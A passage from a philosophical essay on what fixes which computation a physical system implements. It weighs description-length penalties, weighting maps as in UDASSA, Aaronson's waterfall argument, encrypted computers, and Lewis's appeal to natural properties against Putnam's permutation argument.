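This is one in 4 for two inputs, one in 16 for three and one in 65,536 for five. So we cannot expect ties of this kind to disappear as systems get larger.

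Two maps can also tie when they divide the same states at different points. Fresco and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Oron Shagrir in which a gate has low, middle and high voltages (1–3, 3–5 and 6–10 volts). Two low inputs give a low output, two high inputs give a high output, and every other combination gives a middle output. The gate computes OR if low counts as 0 and everything else as 1, and AND if high counts as 1 and everything else as 0. Each map needs a single cut-off, at about 3 volts for OR and about 5.5 for AND, and the two numbers are about equally long to write.

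In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir separate disagreements about how to group physical states from disagreements about what the groups stand for. In one of their cases, the readings differ slightly in length. A device that adds its inputs also multiplies if we read each number x as 2ˣ, so 1 + 2 = 3 becomes 2 × 4 = 8. Slide rules work this way. The multiplying map needs an extra instruction to raise 2 to a power, which might take a few dozen bits in one language and almost none in another.

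*Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* objects that nothing is left undetermined once we have specified how a gate responds to every voltage. This is fair if we only want to describe the gate's structure, since the full table for low, middle and high voltages covers both the AND and the OR reading. But we cannot learn from the table whether a high voltage means "true", and we need to know that to say what a system believes, because swapping "true" and "false" turns every belief into its opposite.

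### Trading length against what a map captures

The gate with three voltage ranges has other readings. We could keep all three ranges separate, which takes two cut-offs, or give every voltage the same label, which takes none. Papayannopoulos and colleagues mention the second option in a footnote. It is the one-state map that fits every system, and a rule based only on length would select it.

One way to reward a map for what it captures is to choose the map f with the highest value of

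λ × I(f) − K(f),

where I(f) is the amount of information that the label carries about each voltage reading, and λ is an exchange rate. It sets how many bits of description we will accept for each bit of information per reading.

Suppose that half of the readings are low, a quarter are middle and a quarter are high. A cut-off at 3 volts splits them evenly, so the label carries one bit per reading. Using both cut-offs raises this to 1.5 bits. Specifying a cut-off to the nearest millivolt, out of 10,000 possible values, takes about 13 bits. The scores below ignore the few bits that all three maps share.

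| Map | λ = 10 | λ = 20 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label for everything | **0** | **0** | **0** |
| One cut-off, at 3 volts | −3 | 7 | 87 |
| Two cut-offs | −11 | 4 | 124 |

The uninformative map scores best when λ is 10, the map with one cut-off when λ is 20, and the map with two when λ is 100. Nothing about the gate determines which rate to use. Millhouse's choice between dividing by the machine's complexity and subtracting it raises the same difficulty, because the two methods weigh length against content differently.

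Statistics offers a principled way to weigh complexity against probability. To measure how strongly a surprising event should count against a hypothesis, Bauwens and colleagues multiply the probability the hypothesis gives the event by 2^C, where C is the event's complexity. They do this because about 2^C events are at least as simple, and any of them could have caught our attention. Each extra bit of complexity therefore cancels one halving of the probability. An event with complexity 1,000 and probability 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ scores 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which makes it stronger evidence against the hypothesis than a simpler event with complexity 100 and probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which scores 2⁻⁹⁰⁰.

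We could apply the same rate to interpretation maps by asking which map, together with its machine, gives the shortest complete description of the system's behaviour. Dennett's test for patterns in the black and white dots works this way, since the rule and the list of exceptions have to reproduce the whole frame. But before the penalty can select a map, someone has to decide what counts as the behaviour worth capturing. If the data include every millivolt of random fluctuation, most of the best description will encode noise that no engineer cares about. If they include only whether each voltage is high or low, we have already chosen the grouping that the penalty was supposed to find.

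### Keeping every map and weighting it

One reply to these problems is to keep every map instead of choosing one. Each map gets a weight of 2^(−K), where K is its length in bits, so each additional bit halves the weight. Tied maps then get equal weight, and no cut-off separates acceptable maps from unacceptable ones.

This idea appears in UDASSA, a theory of what observers should expect to experience. According to a wiki page titled *UDASSA*, the computer scientist Wei Dai proposed it on an internet mailing list, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano seems to have reinvented it in 2011. Hal Finney described it to the list in 2005, in a message titled *UD + ASSA*. "UD" stands for "universal distribution", which assigns each string of bits the probability that a universal machine will print it when given a random program, roughly 2^(−K). "ASSA" stands for "absolute self-selection assumption",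 the rule that we should reason as if our present moment of experience were drawn at random from all such moments, weighted by these probabilities.

In *Summary of UDASSA*, Finney suspected that most of the weight of observers like us comes from programs with two parts, one that generates a universe and one that picks the observer out of it. The second part works as an interpretation map from physics to a mind. A fairly short program should be enough to pick a person out of a description of our universe, but picking the same person out of the molecules of a wall takes a far longer one, as it did with Putnam's rock, so the wall contributes almost nothing to that person's weight. Brian Tomasik suggests a similar weighting on the Reducing Suffering website.

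Weighting deals well with large numbers of absurd maps, even though long programs vastly outnumber short ones. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) gives the standard result that, among all programs that print the same object, those at least k bits longer than the shortest have a combined share of the weight no greater than a fixed multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. Each extra bit halves that limit, so the programs close to the shortest have nearly all the weight.

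The choice of machine matters even more than before, however, because a constant of c bits in the length becomes a factor of up to 2^c in the weight. In the earlier four-state machine example, language U gives the clock-reading map about 10⁴² times the weight of the direct map, while language V gives the direct map about 10⁴⁵ times the weight of the clock-reading map. Each language therefore makes a different map practically certain. Levin warned that where complexity appears in an exponent, we can accept constants of only tens of bits.

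Dai gave up UDASSA partly for this reason. In *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, which reprints his messages from 2007, he argued that there are infinitely many universal machines and that nobody knows what would count as a justification for preferring one. He tried replacing programs with descriptions in set theory, which covers more of mathematics, but then he had to choose among formal set theories.

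Weighting also has the problem of the uninformative map. If we add up the weights to decide what a system computes, the one-state machine gets the largest share because its map is so short. Finney's summary avoids a similar result, that we should expect to be a table or the number 3, by considering only objects similar to us in nature and about as complex. That is sensible, but it means that someone has to specify the kind of object before we can learn anything about it from the weights.

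It is also unclear whether the weights are probabilities, degrees of existence, degrees of consciousness or something else. Dai came to think that they measure how much one cares. He imagined that a mad scientist has uploaded him to a computer and will support his family if he correctly guesses whether a ten-sided die landed on 0. If it did, the scientist makes 90 extra copies of him before he answers. If Dai counts copies, he should be 91% confident that the die landed on 0. But he would still answer "no", because that answer helps his family in nine cases out of ten. His decision depends on how much weight he gives to the outcomes for his family, and he thought that such weights could reasonably differ between people. If Dai is right, two people who weight the maps of a wall differently might disagree only about what they value.

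### Choosing a labelling for a purpose

Curtis-Trudel proposes a different way to give up uniqueness. On his account, a system implements a computation only relative to a labelling scheme, which groups physical states into types and assigns each type a mathematical value. He compares this to Frege's remark about a pile of playing cards, whose number we cannot give until we know whether to count cards or packs. The answers 52 and 1 are both correct, but that does not make counting trivial.

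Once a scheme is fixed, what a system computes is an empirical question. If high voltage means 1, we can test whether a circuit is an AND gate and find that it isn't. Engineers have good reasons for choosing one scheme over another, because they build circuits to be reliable and to solve particular problems. Neuroscientists have to look for a scheme that fits what they know about the brain and connects to behaviour. Where several schemes fit equally well, Curtis-Trudel is content to choose between them by convention or convenience.

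This works well when the investigator's purpose settles which map to use. Someone who buys a chip to compute AND can follow the manufacturer's labels. It works less well for beliefs. Suppose a robot's memory cell is at high voltage. One investigator reads high voltage as "it is raining", and another reads it as "it is not raining". The two counts of the playing cards answered different questions, but both investigators are asking what the robot takes the weather to be, so at most one of them is right.

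Curtis-Trudel has a partial answer, because he requires a scheme for a natural system to fit its inputs and outputs as we describe them in non-computational terms. The same requirement is reasonable for the robot. If the voltage goes high when water hits a sensor, and the robot then opens an umbrella, the high voltage can be read as "it is raining" but not as "it is not raining". But then the robot's connections to the world determine the reading, and the investigator's interests play no part. Curtis-Trudel does not claim that the choice of a scheme determines what an agent believes. He leaves open whether some schemes are privileged in a deeper sense, and he thinks cognitive science should decide whether to explain thinking in terms of representations at all.

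Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, propose using the agent's own functions instead. When a system's internal workings allow several readings, they consider what the system is for, including its distant effects on the world. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf discuss a neuron that helps a locust escape from objects on a collision course. Part of the neuron can be read as adding its inputs, or as multiplying them if the inputs are logarithms. Whether they are logarithms doesn't depend on the investigator's preference, and researchers have to examine the surrounding structures to find out which reading explains the escape.

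Functions may still fail to decide between readings when the things they refer to have nearly always occurred together. The neuron's signal could stand for an approaching object or for a dark patch growing on the retina. Throughout the locust's history, one has rarely occurred without the other, and jumping away was the right response to both. An experimenter can produce the patch without the object by showing the locust an expanding disc on a screen. The locust then has a false belief about an object on the first reading and a true belief about its own retina on the second.

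## Penalising the computation the map performs

The clock-reading map can be short and still perform a machine's entire computation, because it runs the machine's rules itself. Its running time therefore grows with the number of steps the machine has taken. A map that reads a small computer's 64 kilobytes of memory directly looks at 524,288 memory cells, whether the computer has taken ten steps or ten trillion. The clock-reading map has to simulate every one of those steps. If we limit each reading to ten million operations, the direct map always stays within the limit, but the clock-reading map exceeds it once the computer has run for ten million steps.

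Penalising memory use has a similar effect. The clock-reading map needs enough memory to hold a full working copy of the computer, while the direct map can read one cell at a time and needs little more than a counter.

### Aaronson's waterfall

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson answered Putnam and Searle by considering how much computation a map performs. He discussed a version of their argument that uses a waterfall. The laws of physics take each initial state of the waterfall to a final state, and if the laws are reversible, different initial states lead to different final states. We can choose n initial states s₁ to sₙ, with final states t₁ to tₙ, and let σ be any rule that shuffles the numbers from 1 to n. If we label each sᵢ with i and each tᵢ with σ(i), the waterfall "computes" σ. For chess, σ could take the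 number for a board position to the number for that position together with a good move.

Aaronson asked how anyone would use this waterfall to choose a move. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A waterfall plays chess only if someone could get chess moves out of it, by encoding a position as an initial state, letting the water fall, and reading a good move from the final state.
2. The encoding and reading must be easier than playing chess without the waterfall. Otherwise, whoever does them is playing the chess.
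3. Any encoding and reading that produced good moves would almost certainly solve the chess problem by themselves, with no essential help from the water.
4. So the waterfall does not play chess.

The third premise is the one that needs defending. Aaronson conjectured that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good program that doesn't and that needs similar time and memory. He had no proof, and thought certainty would require detailed knowledge of the physics of waterfalls. If the conjecture is true, it answers Searle's complaint that an observer has to assign the 0s and 1s, because how much computation the waterfall saves doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the water.

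The argument assumes a reasonable way of writing down the waterfall's states. Aaronson compares this to factoring, which would be trivial if whole numbers were always written as lists of their prime factors. A notation for final states that had good chess moves built into it would likewise make the waterfall look useful. He replies that describing the water in such a notation would already require solving a chess problem. This is sensible, but the test still depends on a choice of language, as description length does.

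### Why the helper must be weak

Computer scientists call a procedure that solves one problem with the help of a device for another a reduction, and they call the device an oracle. Suppose we have a machine that only squares numbers. We can use it to multiply, because

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4.

To multiply 43 by 37, we give the machine their sum and difference, 80 and 6. It returns the squares, 6,400 and 36, and we subtract to get 6,364 and divide by four to get 1,591. Someone who can only add, subtract and divide by four can now multiply, so the machine has done part of the multiplication. But someone who can already multiply could "reduce" multiplication to a doorbell, because they could do the whole calculation themselves and ignore the doorbell.

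Complexity theorists ran into this problem when they tried to define the hardest problems in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. A polynomial-time program with an oracle for any problem in P can solve every other problem in P, because it can ignore the oracle and solve the other problem itself. Theorists therefore couldn't define a hardest problem as one whose oracle lets such a program solve all the others, since every problem in P would qualify.

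So theorists restrict the program much more severely. A common choice is LOGSPACE, which allows an amount of working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million bits, that is some multiple of twenty bits, too few to store the input. Aaronson concluded that "this waterfall computes chess" is an empty claim unless a computer too weak to play chess could encode the positions and read out the moves.

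### With and without the waterfall

We can apply the test by comparing a program that can query the physical system with one that can't. The system's answers don't count towards the first program's computation. The system's contribution is the computation that the first program avoids.

A laptop that plays chess does well on this test. A program that uses it only has to send a description of 64 squares and receive a move, which takes perhaps a few hundred operations, while a program without it may have to examine millions of positions to find an equally good move.

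Using the labelled waterfall takes five steps:

1. Work out the position's number, i.
2. Put the waterfall into state sᵢ.
3. Observe the final state, tᵢ.
4. Work out from tᵢ which number i was.
5. Calculate σ(i) and read off the move.

Calculating σ(i) means finding a good move in position i. A program that skips the waterfall and does only the first and last steps therefore gives the same move and finishes sooner. We could make the last step fast by storing a good move for every position in a table of more than 10⁴⁰ entries, but the program without the waterfall could use the same table.

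This comparison also applies to Mallah's scale, whose pointer "tests" whether a set of weights encodes a prime number. With thirty weights, the map needs at most about 33,000 trial divisions, so our limit of ten million operations would allow it. The comparison rejects it because the observer would have to do the same divisions without the scale.

This treatment of the waterfall covers only the labelling from Putnam's and Searle's argument. A more sophisticated program might use the waterfall many times, with each final state determining the next initial state. We need Aaronson's conjecture to rule out useful programs of that kind.

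### Adding time to description length

A time limit excludes the clock-reading map on long runs but lets in lookup tables, which are fast to consult and enormously long. A penalty on length does the reverse when the machine is simple. Two standard measures take account of both, and *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) contrasts them. One, written Kᵗ, is the length of the shortest program that produces an object within a fixed time limit t. The other, which Leonid Levin introduced, has no limit and adds the logarithm of the running time to the length. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) gives a formula for it, which in the notation used here is

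Kt(x | y) = the smallest value of |p| + log₂ t,

where p is a program that prints x from y in t steps, and |p| is its length in bits.

Levin's measure adds one bit to a program's complexity for each doubling of its running time. This rate is natural because it gives about the same complexity to storing an answer as to finding it by blind search. Suppose a map needs a password of k bits. A program can store the password, which takes k bits and almost no time. Or it can try every possible password, which takes a few lines of code and up to 2ᵏ attempts, adding about k bits for the running time.

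Baez and Stay's *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) points out that Levin's measure, unlike K, is computable. When computing K, we can never be sure that some short program still running won't eventually print x. Levin's measure adds m bits to a program's length once it has run for 2ᵐ steps, so we can stop running it when its total exceeds that of a program we already know prints x.

The time term also depends much less on the reference machine than the length does. According to *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022), running a program through a suitable universal machine multiplies its running time t by a factor of order log t. Even for 10⁶⁰ steps, this adds only about eight bits to the time term, plus a constant.

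But taking a logarithm makes the penalty very small. Aaronson estimates that perfect chess on an ordinary board would take about 10⁶⁰ steps. Levin's measure adds about 200 bits for that many steps, less than the few thousand bits we allowed for finding one variable in a laptop. The table compares the logarithmic penalty with a harsher penalty of one bit per thousand steps, for a small computer that has run for a trillion steps. We count each simulated step as one operation.

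| Penalty | Direct map | Clock-reading map |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 5,000 bits | 330,000 bits |
| Length plus log₂ of time (Levin) | 5,019 bits | 330,040 bits |
| Length plus one bit per thousand steps | about 5,500 bits | about a billion bits |

Levin's measure ranks the direct map first, but almost entirely because of the map's length. To make running time matter, we have to give it more weight. Baez and Stay describe Levin's formula as one of a continuum of measures that give different relative weights to length and the logarithm of running time, and they note that the same framework can also penalise memory use. To penalise 10⁶⁰ steps as much as 330,000 bits of length, we would need to multiply the logarithm by about 1,650, and the theory gives no reason to choose that number.

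### Cheap computations

Even with a penalty on running time, the clock-reading map can still score better than the direct map on a laptop that runs the four-state machine. A machine with four states and no input must start repeating itself within four steps, so the clock-reading map, which is already short, is also fast. It needs only one division to find the machine's state after a trillion steps.

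Aaronson's comparison also wrongly rules out some real hardware. A program that uses an AND chip has to set two voltages and read a third, while a program that computes AND without the chip needs only one operation. By this test the chip contributes nothing to the computation, even though engineers buy AND chips to compute AND.

We can repair the test by weakening the helper, as theorists did for P. Suppose a map may apply one voltage cut-off to each wire but may not combine information from different wires. Such a map cannot compute AND, so if the readings match the table for AND, the chip must have computed it. The same kind of rule excludes the warming rock as a NOT gate, because no single cut-off gives 0 for T and T+2 degrees but 1 for T+1 and T+3.

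This rule also excludes the intended map for some ordinary wiring. Many cables carry each bit as the difference between the voltages on two wires, so the map has to subtract one voltage from the other. We could permit subtraction, but we would then have to decide which other operations to permit, and the line between reading a signal and processing it would depend on the hardware. The exact line hardly matters for a chess computer, because reading a move takes far less computation than finding one, but it determines the answer for a logic gate.

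### What complexity theory has proved

Even for hard computations, we often lack a proof that the unaided program must be slow. Chess on an n-by-n board is one exception, because theorists have proved that no polynomial-time program can play it perfectly for every n. If a device did so with a map that took only polynomial time, the device would have to be doing the hard part. The proof has little bearing on the ordinary eight-by-eight board, since any problem of fixed size takes a fixed number of steps. Aaronson replies that results about growth are usually a good guide at practical sizes. The proof also shows only that chess is hard, not that a waterfall is useless for playing it.

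*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog, describes another exception. In November 2026, OpenAI proved that any arithmetic circuit that multiplies two n-by-n matrices needs at least n^2.25 / 2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 10,000, that is 500 million. A map that only copies numbers into a device and out again performs none of these operations, so a device that returns the right product has saved at least 500 million of them by this count. The bound does not cover programs that work on the individual binary digits of the numbers.

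Most of the separations between complexity classes that philosophers want to rely on are unproved. Theorists strongly believe that LOGSPACE is smaller than P, but if the two were equal, a LOGSPACE helper could solve every problem in P without an oracle, so the restriction would have no effect. It is also unknown whether P equals NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, in November 2026, but Fortnow sees no technique in that work for separating the traditional classes.

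Some assumptions about how much computation a problem requires have turned out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions can all hold together, takes time exponential in the number of variables, n. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, reports that an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October with an algorithm that takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps. That is still far too slow for large n, but the running time of the best program we know is only an upper limit on the running time of the best program there is. So even if using a waterfall seems to reduce the computation needed, there may be an equally fast program we haven't found that doesn't use the waterfall.

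### The encrypted computer

Encryption can also make the intended map require a lot of computation. American Scientist's *Alice and Bob in Cipherspace* describes fully homomorphic encryption, which lets Bob run programs on an encrypted file from Alice without being able to read it. The results are encrypted too, and only Alice has the key. IEEE's *What Is Homomorphic Encryption?* connects the technique with Craig Gentry's 2009 dissertation.

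A toy version uses a secret odd number as the key, say 101. Alice encrypts a bit by taking a multiple of 101, adding a small even number and then adding the bit. So 1 might become 707 + 6 + 1 = 714, and 0 might become 404 + 4 + 0 = 408. She decrypts by dividing by 101 and checking whether the remainder is odd or even. If Bob multiplies the two encrypted bits, he gets 291,312. Alice divides this by 101 and gets a remainder of 28, which is even, so the answer is 0. Bob has computed "1 AND 0" without learning either bit. Real schemes use much larger numbers and have to stop the remainders from growing too big.

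Suppose a computer runs a machine M in this way, with a key generated from 128 random bits. A map that contains the key can easily decrypt the computer's states, but a map without it might have to try 2¹²⁸ keys, or about 3 × 10³⁸, before the decrypted states formed an orderly run of some program. Whether the computer implements M therefore seems to depend on whether the map contains the key.

If the key is part of the map, it adds 128 bits to the map's length and very little to its running time. The encrypted computer then passes Aaronson's comparison whenever M runs for long enough, because a program that uses the computer only has to encrypt the input and decrypt the output, not run M. A map is an abstract function, so this remains true after everyone has lost the key. This answer implies that a computer might be running a program that nobody could ever feasibly discover.

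The penalty has to count the length of the key, because a key as long as the complete record of a rock's states could turn that record into a run of any program by listing which bits to change. Such a key would be another version of Putnam's lookup table. A 128-bit key can supply at most about 128 bits of M's structure, and the small computer's program and memory contain 330,000 bits.

If the key is part of the physical system, the map can be a general instruction to fetch the key from wherever it is and decrypt with it. But then destroying the key changes what the computer is doing. In *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, the blogger jessicata (2025) argued against this for a conscious mind running on an encrypted computer, using a thought experiment credited to Aaronson. Someone moves the key away from the computer one centimetre at a time until it is a light-year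 away, then destroys it. It is hard to believe that moving the key one more centimetre could switch off the mind when nothing in the computer has changed.

The argument is weaker for computation in general, because "implementing M" might be a relation between a computer and a key, much as being a widow is a relation to someone who has died. A woman can become a widow because of a death on another continent, with no immediate change in her own body. It is much less plausible that someone's beliefs or feelings could depend on a distant key.

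We could also leave the key out of both, so that the map has to search for it. The encrypted computer then does not implement M under any realistic time limit. But suppose that someone guesses the key a year later and decrypts the result of a year-long calculation. Guessing the key did not perform the calculation, so the computer must have done it. jessicata makes a similar point about a company that encrypts simulated workers to get their work done without their experiencing it.

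A mailing-list post, *Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, asks how an encrypted mind could have access to its own thoughts without knowing the key. A defender can answer that the mind doesn't need the key, because its thoughts are steps of M, which never decrypts anything. *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (2020) instead argues from a simplified form of homomorphic encryption that no algorithm can reproduce a particular person's conscious experience.

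According to jessicata, if a mind were encrypted, no efficient procedure would lead from the physical facts to the mental ones. Either the mental facts are not efficiently computable from anything real, or reality has more computing power than physics does, or reality contains information that physics leaves out. J Bostock, in a comment on the post, finds the first option the most intuitive and sees no reason why someone who knows the physical state of a brain should be able to compute its contents efficiently. That seems right, and we should expect it if the key is part of the map. A penalty can count the resources needed to store and apply a map without counting the search needed to find it.

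The assumption that the search is infeasible is also unproved, and it has recently become a little weaker. Many homomorphic schemes rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) reports that Anthropic has found a quantum algorithm that solves some problems on lattices with extra algebraic structure in quasi-polynomial time. Such a running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. In CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers*, the Ethereum co-founder says that this affects the efficient homomorphic schemes BFV and CKKS but not GSW, which is slower and uses lattices without the extra structure. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's other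 results increased its confidence in unstructured lattices.

The attack is far from practical. Researchers told NPR, in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), that it would need at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, and therefore far more atoms than the observable universe contains. But it matters if we judge a map by how the computation it requires grows with the size of the problem. For the schemes that the algorithm breaks, a rule that allows quasi-polynomial quantum computation would accept a map that searches for the key, while a rule that allows only polynomial time on an ordinary computer might reject it. If the map already contains the key, it doesn't have to search, so both rules accept the encrypted computer as an implementation of M.

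## Restricting maps to natural properties

Limits on length and computation both depend on already having a reasonable way to write down physical states. A third restriction would supply one by letting a map group states only by natural properties, those that mark real similarities among things. High voltages resemble one another, but the states in Putnam's group "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" have nothing obvious in common except that the rock passed through them in alternate minutes.

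### Grue

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", which shows that we can't recognise natural properties by their short definitions. Before some date t, a thing is grue if it is green; from t onward, it is grue if it is blue. Every emerald seen before t was therefore both green and grue. The evidence fits the prediction that emeralds will still be green after t just as well as the prediction that they will be grue, and so blue.

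The definition of "grue" is longer than that of "green" and mentions a date only if we take "green" and "blue" as basic, so we can't reject "grue" on those grounds without first justifying that choice. In those terms, "grue" means green before t and blue from then on, and "bleen" means blue before t and green from then on. But someone whose basic colour words are "grue" and "bleen" needs a date to define "green", which means grue before t and bleen from then on.

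Interpretation maps can have the same defect. Suppose someone reads high voltage as 1 until midnight and as 0 afterwards. Under this map, an AND gate turns into an OR gate at midnight although nothing in the circuit changes. In ordinary terms, the map's description is perhaps a few dozen bits longer than the usual one's, because it has to include the switch at midnight. In a language with a basic word for "high before midnight or low after it", this map has the shorter description, and the invariance theorem can't settle which map is simpler when the gap is this small.

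### Putnam's permutation argument

Putnam used a similar freedom to argue that the world cannot settle what our words refer to. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, reconstructs the argument from a view he calls global descriptivism, on which the correct interpretation of a language is whichever one makes its speakers' total theory of the world true. But any world that contains enough things can make any consistent theory true, because we can choose what each word stands for after looking at the world. A perfected theory therefore could not be false, whatever the world was like. Putnam accepted this, but Lewis found it incredible and concluded that something besides the theory must constrain reference.

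One step in the argument is to shuffle the objects in a sensible interpretation. In a world that contains only Billy, the Taj Mahal and the Moon, the Taj Mahal could stand in for Billy, the Moon for the Taj Mahal, and Billy for the Moon. (Billy and the Taj Mahal are borrowed from Williams (2007), *Eligibility and Inscrutability*.) Under the shuffled interpretation, every name refers to the stand-in for its usual referent, and every predicate applies to the stand-ins for the things it usually applies to.

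| Expression | Usual interpretation | Shuffled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Billy" | Billy | the Taj Mahal |
| "the Taj Mahal" | the Taj Mahal | the Moon |
| "the Moon" | the Moon | Billy |
| "runs" | Billy | the Taj Mahal |
| "is on Earth" | Billy, the Taj Mahal | the Taj Mahal, the Moon |

"Billy runs" is still true, because "Billy" now refers to the Taj Mahal and "runs" applies to it. "The Moon is on Earth" is still false. "Something on Earth does not run" is still true, though the Moon now makes it true instead of the Taj Mahal. In general, if φ takes each object to its stand-in, a name for a becomes a name for φ(a), and a predicate applies to x if it used to apply to φ⁻¹(x). Since φ⁻¹(φ(a)) = a, the two changes cancel out. This is the Push-Through recipe applied to words instead of machine states.

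Shuffling keeps false sentences false, so by itself it shows only that the truth of our sentences doesn't determine what our words refer to. As Williams notes, Putnam needs a stronger theorem to show that an ideal theory must be true.

Beliefs and desires allow the same kind of shuffling. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, describes a person's mind with two functions: C gives each possible world a probability, and V gives it a degree of desirability. An interpretation fits if it makes sense of what the person does after any course of experience. Suppose Ann walks past a cupboard and never opens it. In one world the cupboard contains cups, with probability 0.29 and desirability 10. In another it contains a tiger, with probability 0.01 and desirability −100. Ann sees and does the same things in both worlds. If we swap the two pairs of numbers, the total probability is still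 0.30 and the expected desirability doesn't change, so the new interpretation fits her behaviour equally well. But it describes her as thinking the cupboard is 29 times as likely to contain a tiger as cups, and hoping for the tiger.

### Lewis's reply

Lewis took his solution from the philosopher G. H. Merrill, who had suggested it to Putnam's opponents without endorsing it. On this view, some things and classes are more eligible than others to be what we refer to, because their boundaries follow real similarities and differences. The correct interpretation is the one that best balances eligibility and fit, where fit includes making our theory true. To interpret Ann, Lewis also presumes that people have reasonable beliefs and desires about fairly natural properties. For instance, we should read her as expecting emeralds to stay green unless something she says or does counts against it.

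Eligibility comes in degrees. The class of silver things is more natural than the class of metal things, which is more natural than the class of green things, which is more natural than the class of grue things. All four are far more natural than most classes, which are completely miscellaneous. Fit can outweigh eligibility, as it must, because the word "grue" means grue even though green is more natural.

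Restricting maps to natural properties helps with Saul Kripke's puzzle about what it takes to mean addition by "+". Quaddition gives the same answers as addition for small numbers, but gives 5 whenever one of the numbers exceeds some bound. Suppose a student has never worked with numbers above the bound and, faced with one, would give up and complain that the problem is too hard. Then neither the student's past answers nor facts about what the student would do distinguish adding from quadding. Lewis thought we should interpret the student as adding by default, because quaddition is "worse by a disjunction". The same reasoning applies to a pocket calculator that shows an error message when a sum is too long for its display. We interpret it as an adding machine with a limited range, although its behaviour also fits functions that differ from addition only outside that range.

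Putnam's reply to any proposal of this kind was that it is just more theory. If we add the sentence "our words stand for natural properties" to our total theory, Putnam can reinterpret "natural" along with everything else, so that it applies to whatever the shuffled interpretation assigns to our predicates. The new sentence then comes out true under the shuffled interpretation, so adding it doesn't rule that interpretation out.

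Lewis replied that Putnam's objection confuses requiring an interpretation to assign natural properties with requiring it to make the sentence about naturalness true. He required only the first, and whether an interpretation meets that requirement depends on the properties, not on what anyone calls them. He granted that a sceptic can keep asking what the words in each answer refer to, and that nobody can win such an argument, but an account of reference can still be true. He thought the objection was tempting because we imagine that we set up the rules of reference ourselves, by saying or thinking something.

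Lewis seems right that if naturalness constrains reference, it does so whether or not anyone can state the constraint in words a sceptic will accept. His reply is less useful to someone who has to choose a map for an actual brain or machine. That person needs to know which properties are natural, and a mistake about them will lead to the wrong map.

The restriction also lets Lewis again allow that our best theory may be false. *Lewis on magnetism* stresses this purpose, describing the constraint as meant to make some sentences false that would otherwise be true. If a theory is true only on interpretations that assign miscellaneous classes to its words, it may be wrong about the world.

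### Measuring naturalness

Lewis took the perfectly natural properties to be those of fundamental physics, such as mass, charge and the "colour" of quarks. He counted other properties as more natural the shorter the chains of definition connecting them to these. The chains are long even for cats, pencils and puddles, but Lewis thought they would be far longer for the classes that no sensible interpretation uses.

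Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, specifies the language for writing the definitions. It contains only predicates for perfectly natural properties, logical vocabulary such as "and", "not", "every" and "is identical to", and perhaps a term for overlapping parts. We can measure a definition's length by counting its logical connectives, so "has positive charge and a mass of one kilogram" has length 1 if both properties are perfectly natural. An interpretation's score is the total length of the shortest definitions for everything it assigns to words, and a lower score is better.

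The score is a description length in a language fixed in advance. Lewis's theory of scientific laws, which identifies the laws with the simplest and most informative summary of the world, also needs a fixed language. This is because any theory, however complicated, can be stated in three words, "everything is F", if F is a predicate that applies to everything in worlds where the theory is true and to nothing elsewhere. Müller's rigged machine, which prints a long map when it receives a single digit, relies on the same trick. Lewis ruled out such predicates by requiring the basic vocabulary to refer only to perfectly natural properties.

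The measure does well against shuffled interpretations. If "runs" applies to things that run under the usual interpretation, a shuffled one applies it to the objects substituted for them, and that definition contains the usual one plus a description of the shuffle. This doesn't prove that every shuffled interpretation scores worse. A shuffled class might have some other short definition that nobody has noticed, but anyone who defends a particular shuffle has to find that definition.

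Someone could shorten a definition by coining a single connective to replace dozens of ordinary ones, so Williams suggests that we'd need a list of natural logical operations too. The measure also doesn't settle how much fit we should give up for a shorter definition. Lewis called these terms of trade vague and accepted moderate indeterminacy as a result. He doubted, for example, that rabbits are much more eligible than undetached rabbit parts.

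Naturalness also doesn't break exact ties. In the gate that computes either AND or OR, "above 0.85 volts" and "below 0.85 volts" are equally natural, so naturalness can't settle which one stands for 1. Williams mentions a similar case in mathematics, where exchanging *i* and −*i* throughout the complex numbers leaves their algebra unchanged.

Naturalness might settle which of two sensible readings is correct when usage fits both but one is more natural. Physicists before Einstein used the word "mass" in a way that fits both rest mass and relativistic mass, which includes the energy of motion. Lewis treated this as a case of moderate indeterminacy. Williams suggests in the later paper that we may prefer to say Newton was talking about rest mass all along, because it is the more physically interesting quantity. But independent evidence that Newton's word referred to one and not the other is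 hard to find, so the case doesn't test whether naturalness picks the correct reading.

### Williams's result

In the 2007 paper Williams argued that Lewis's measure could reject the intended interpretation of our whole language in favour of an absurd one. He assumed global descriptivism and let the total theory consist of platitudes, the sentences that people find too obvious to question. The construction has four steps:

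1. Suppose that the platitudes are consistent and do not imply that there are infinitely many things. We can then add the sentence "there are exactly n things", for some suitable number n.
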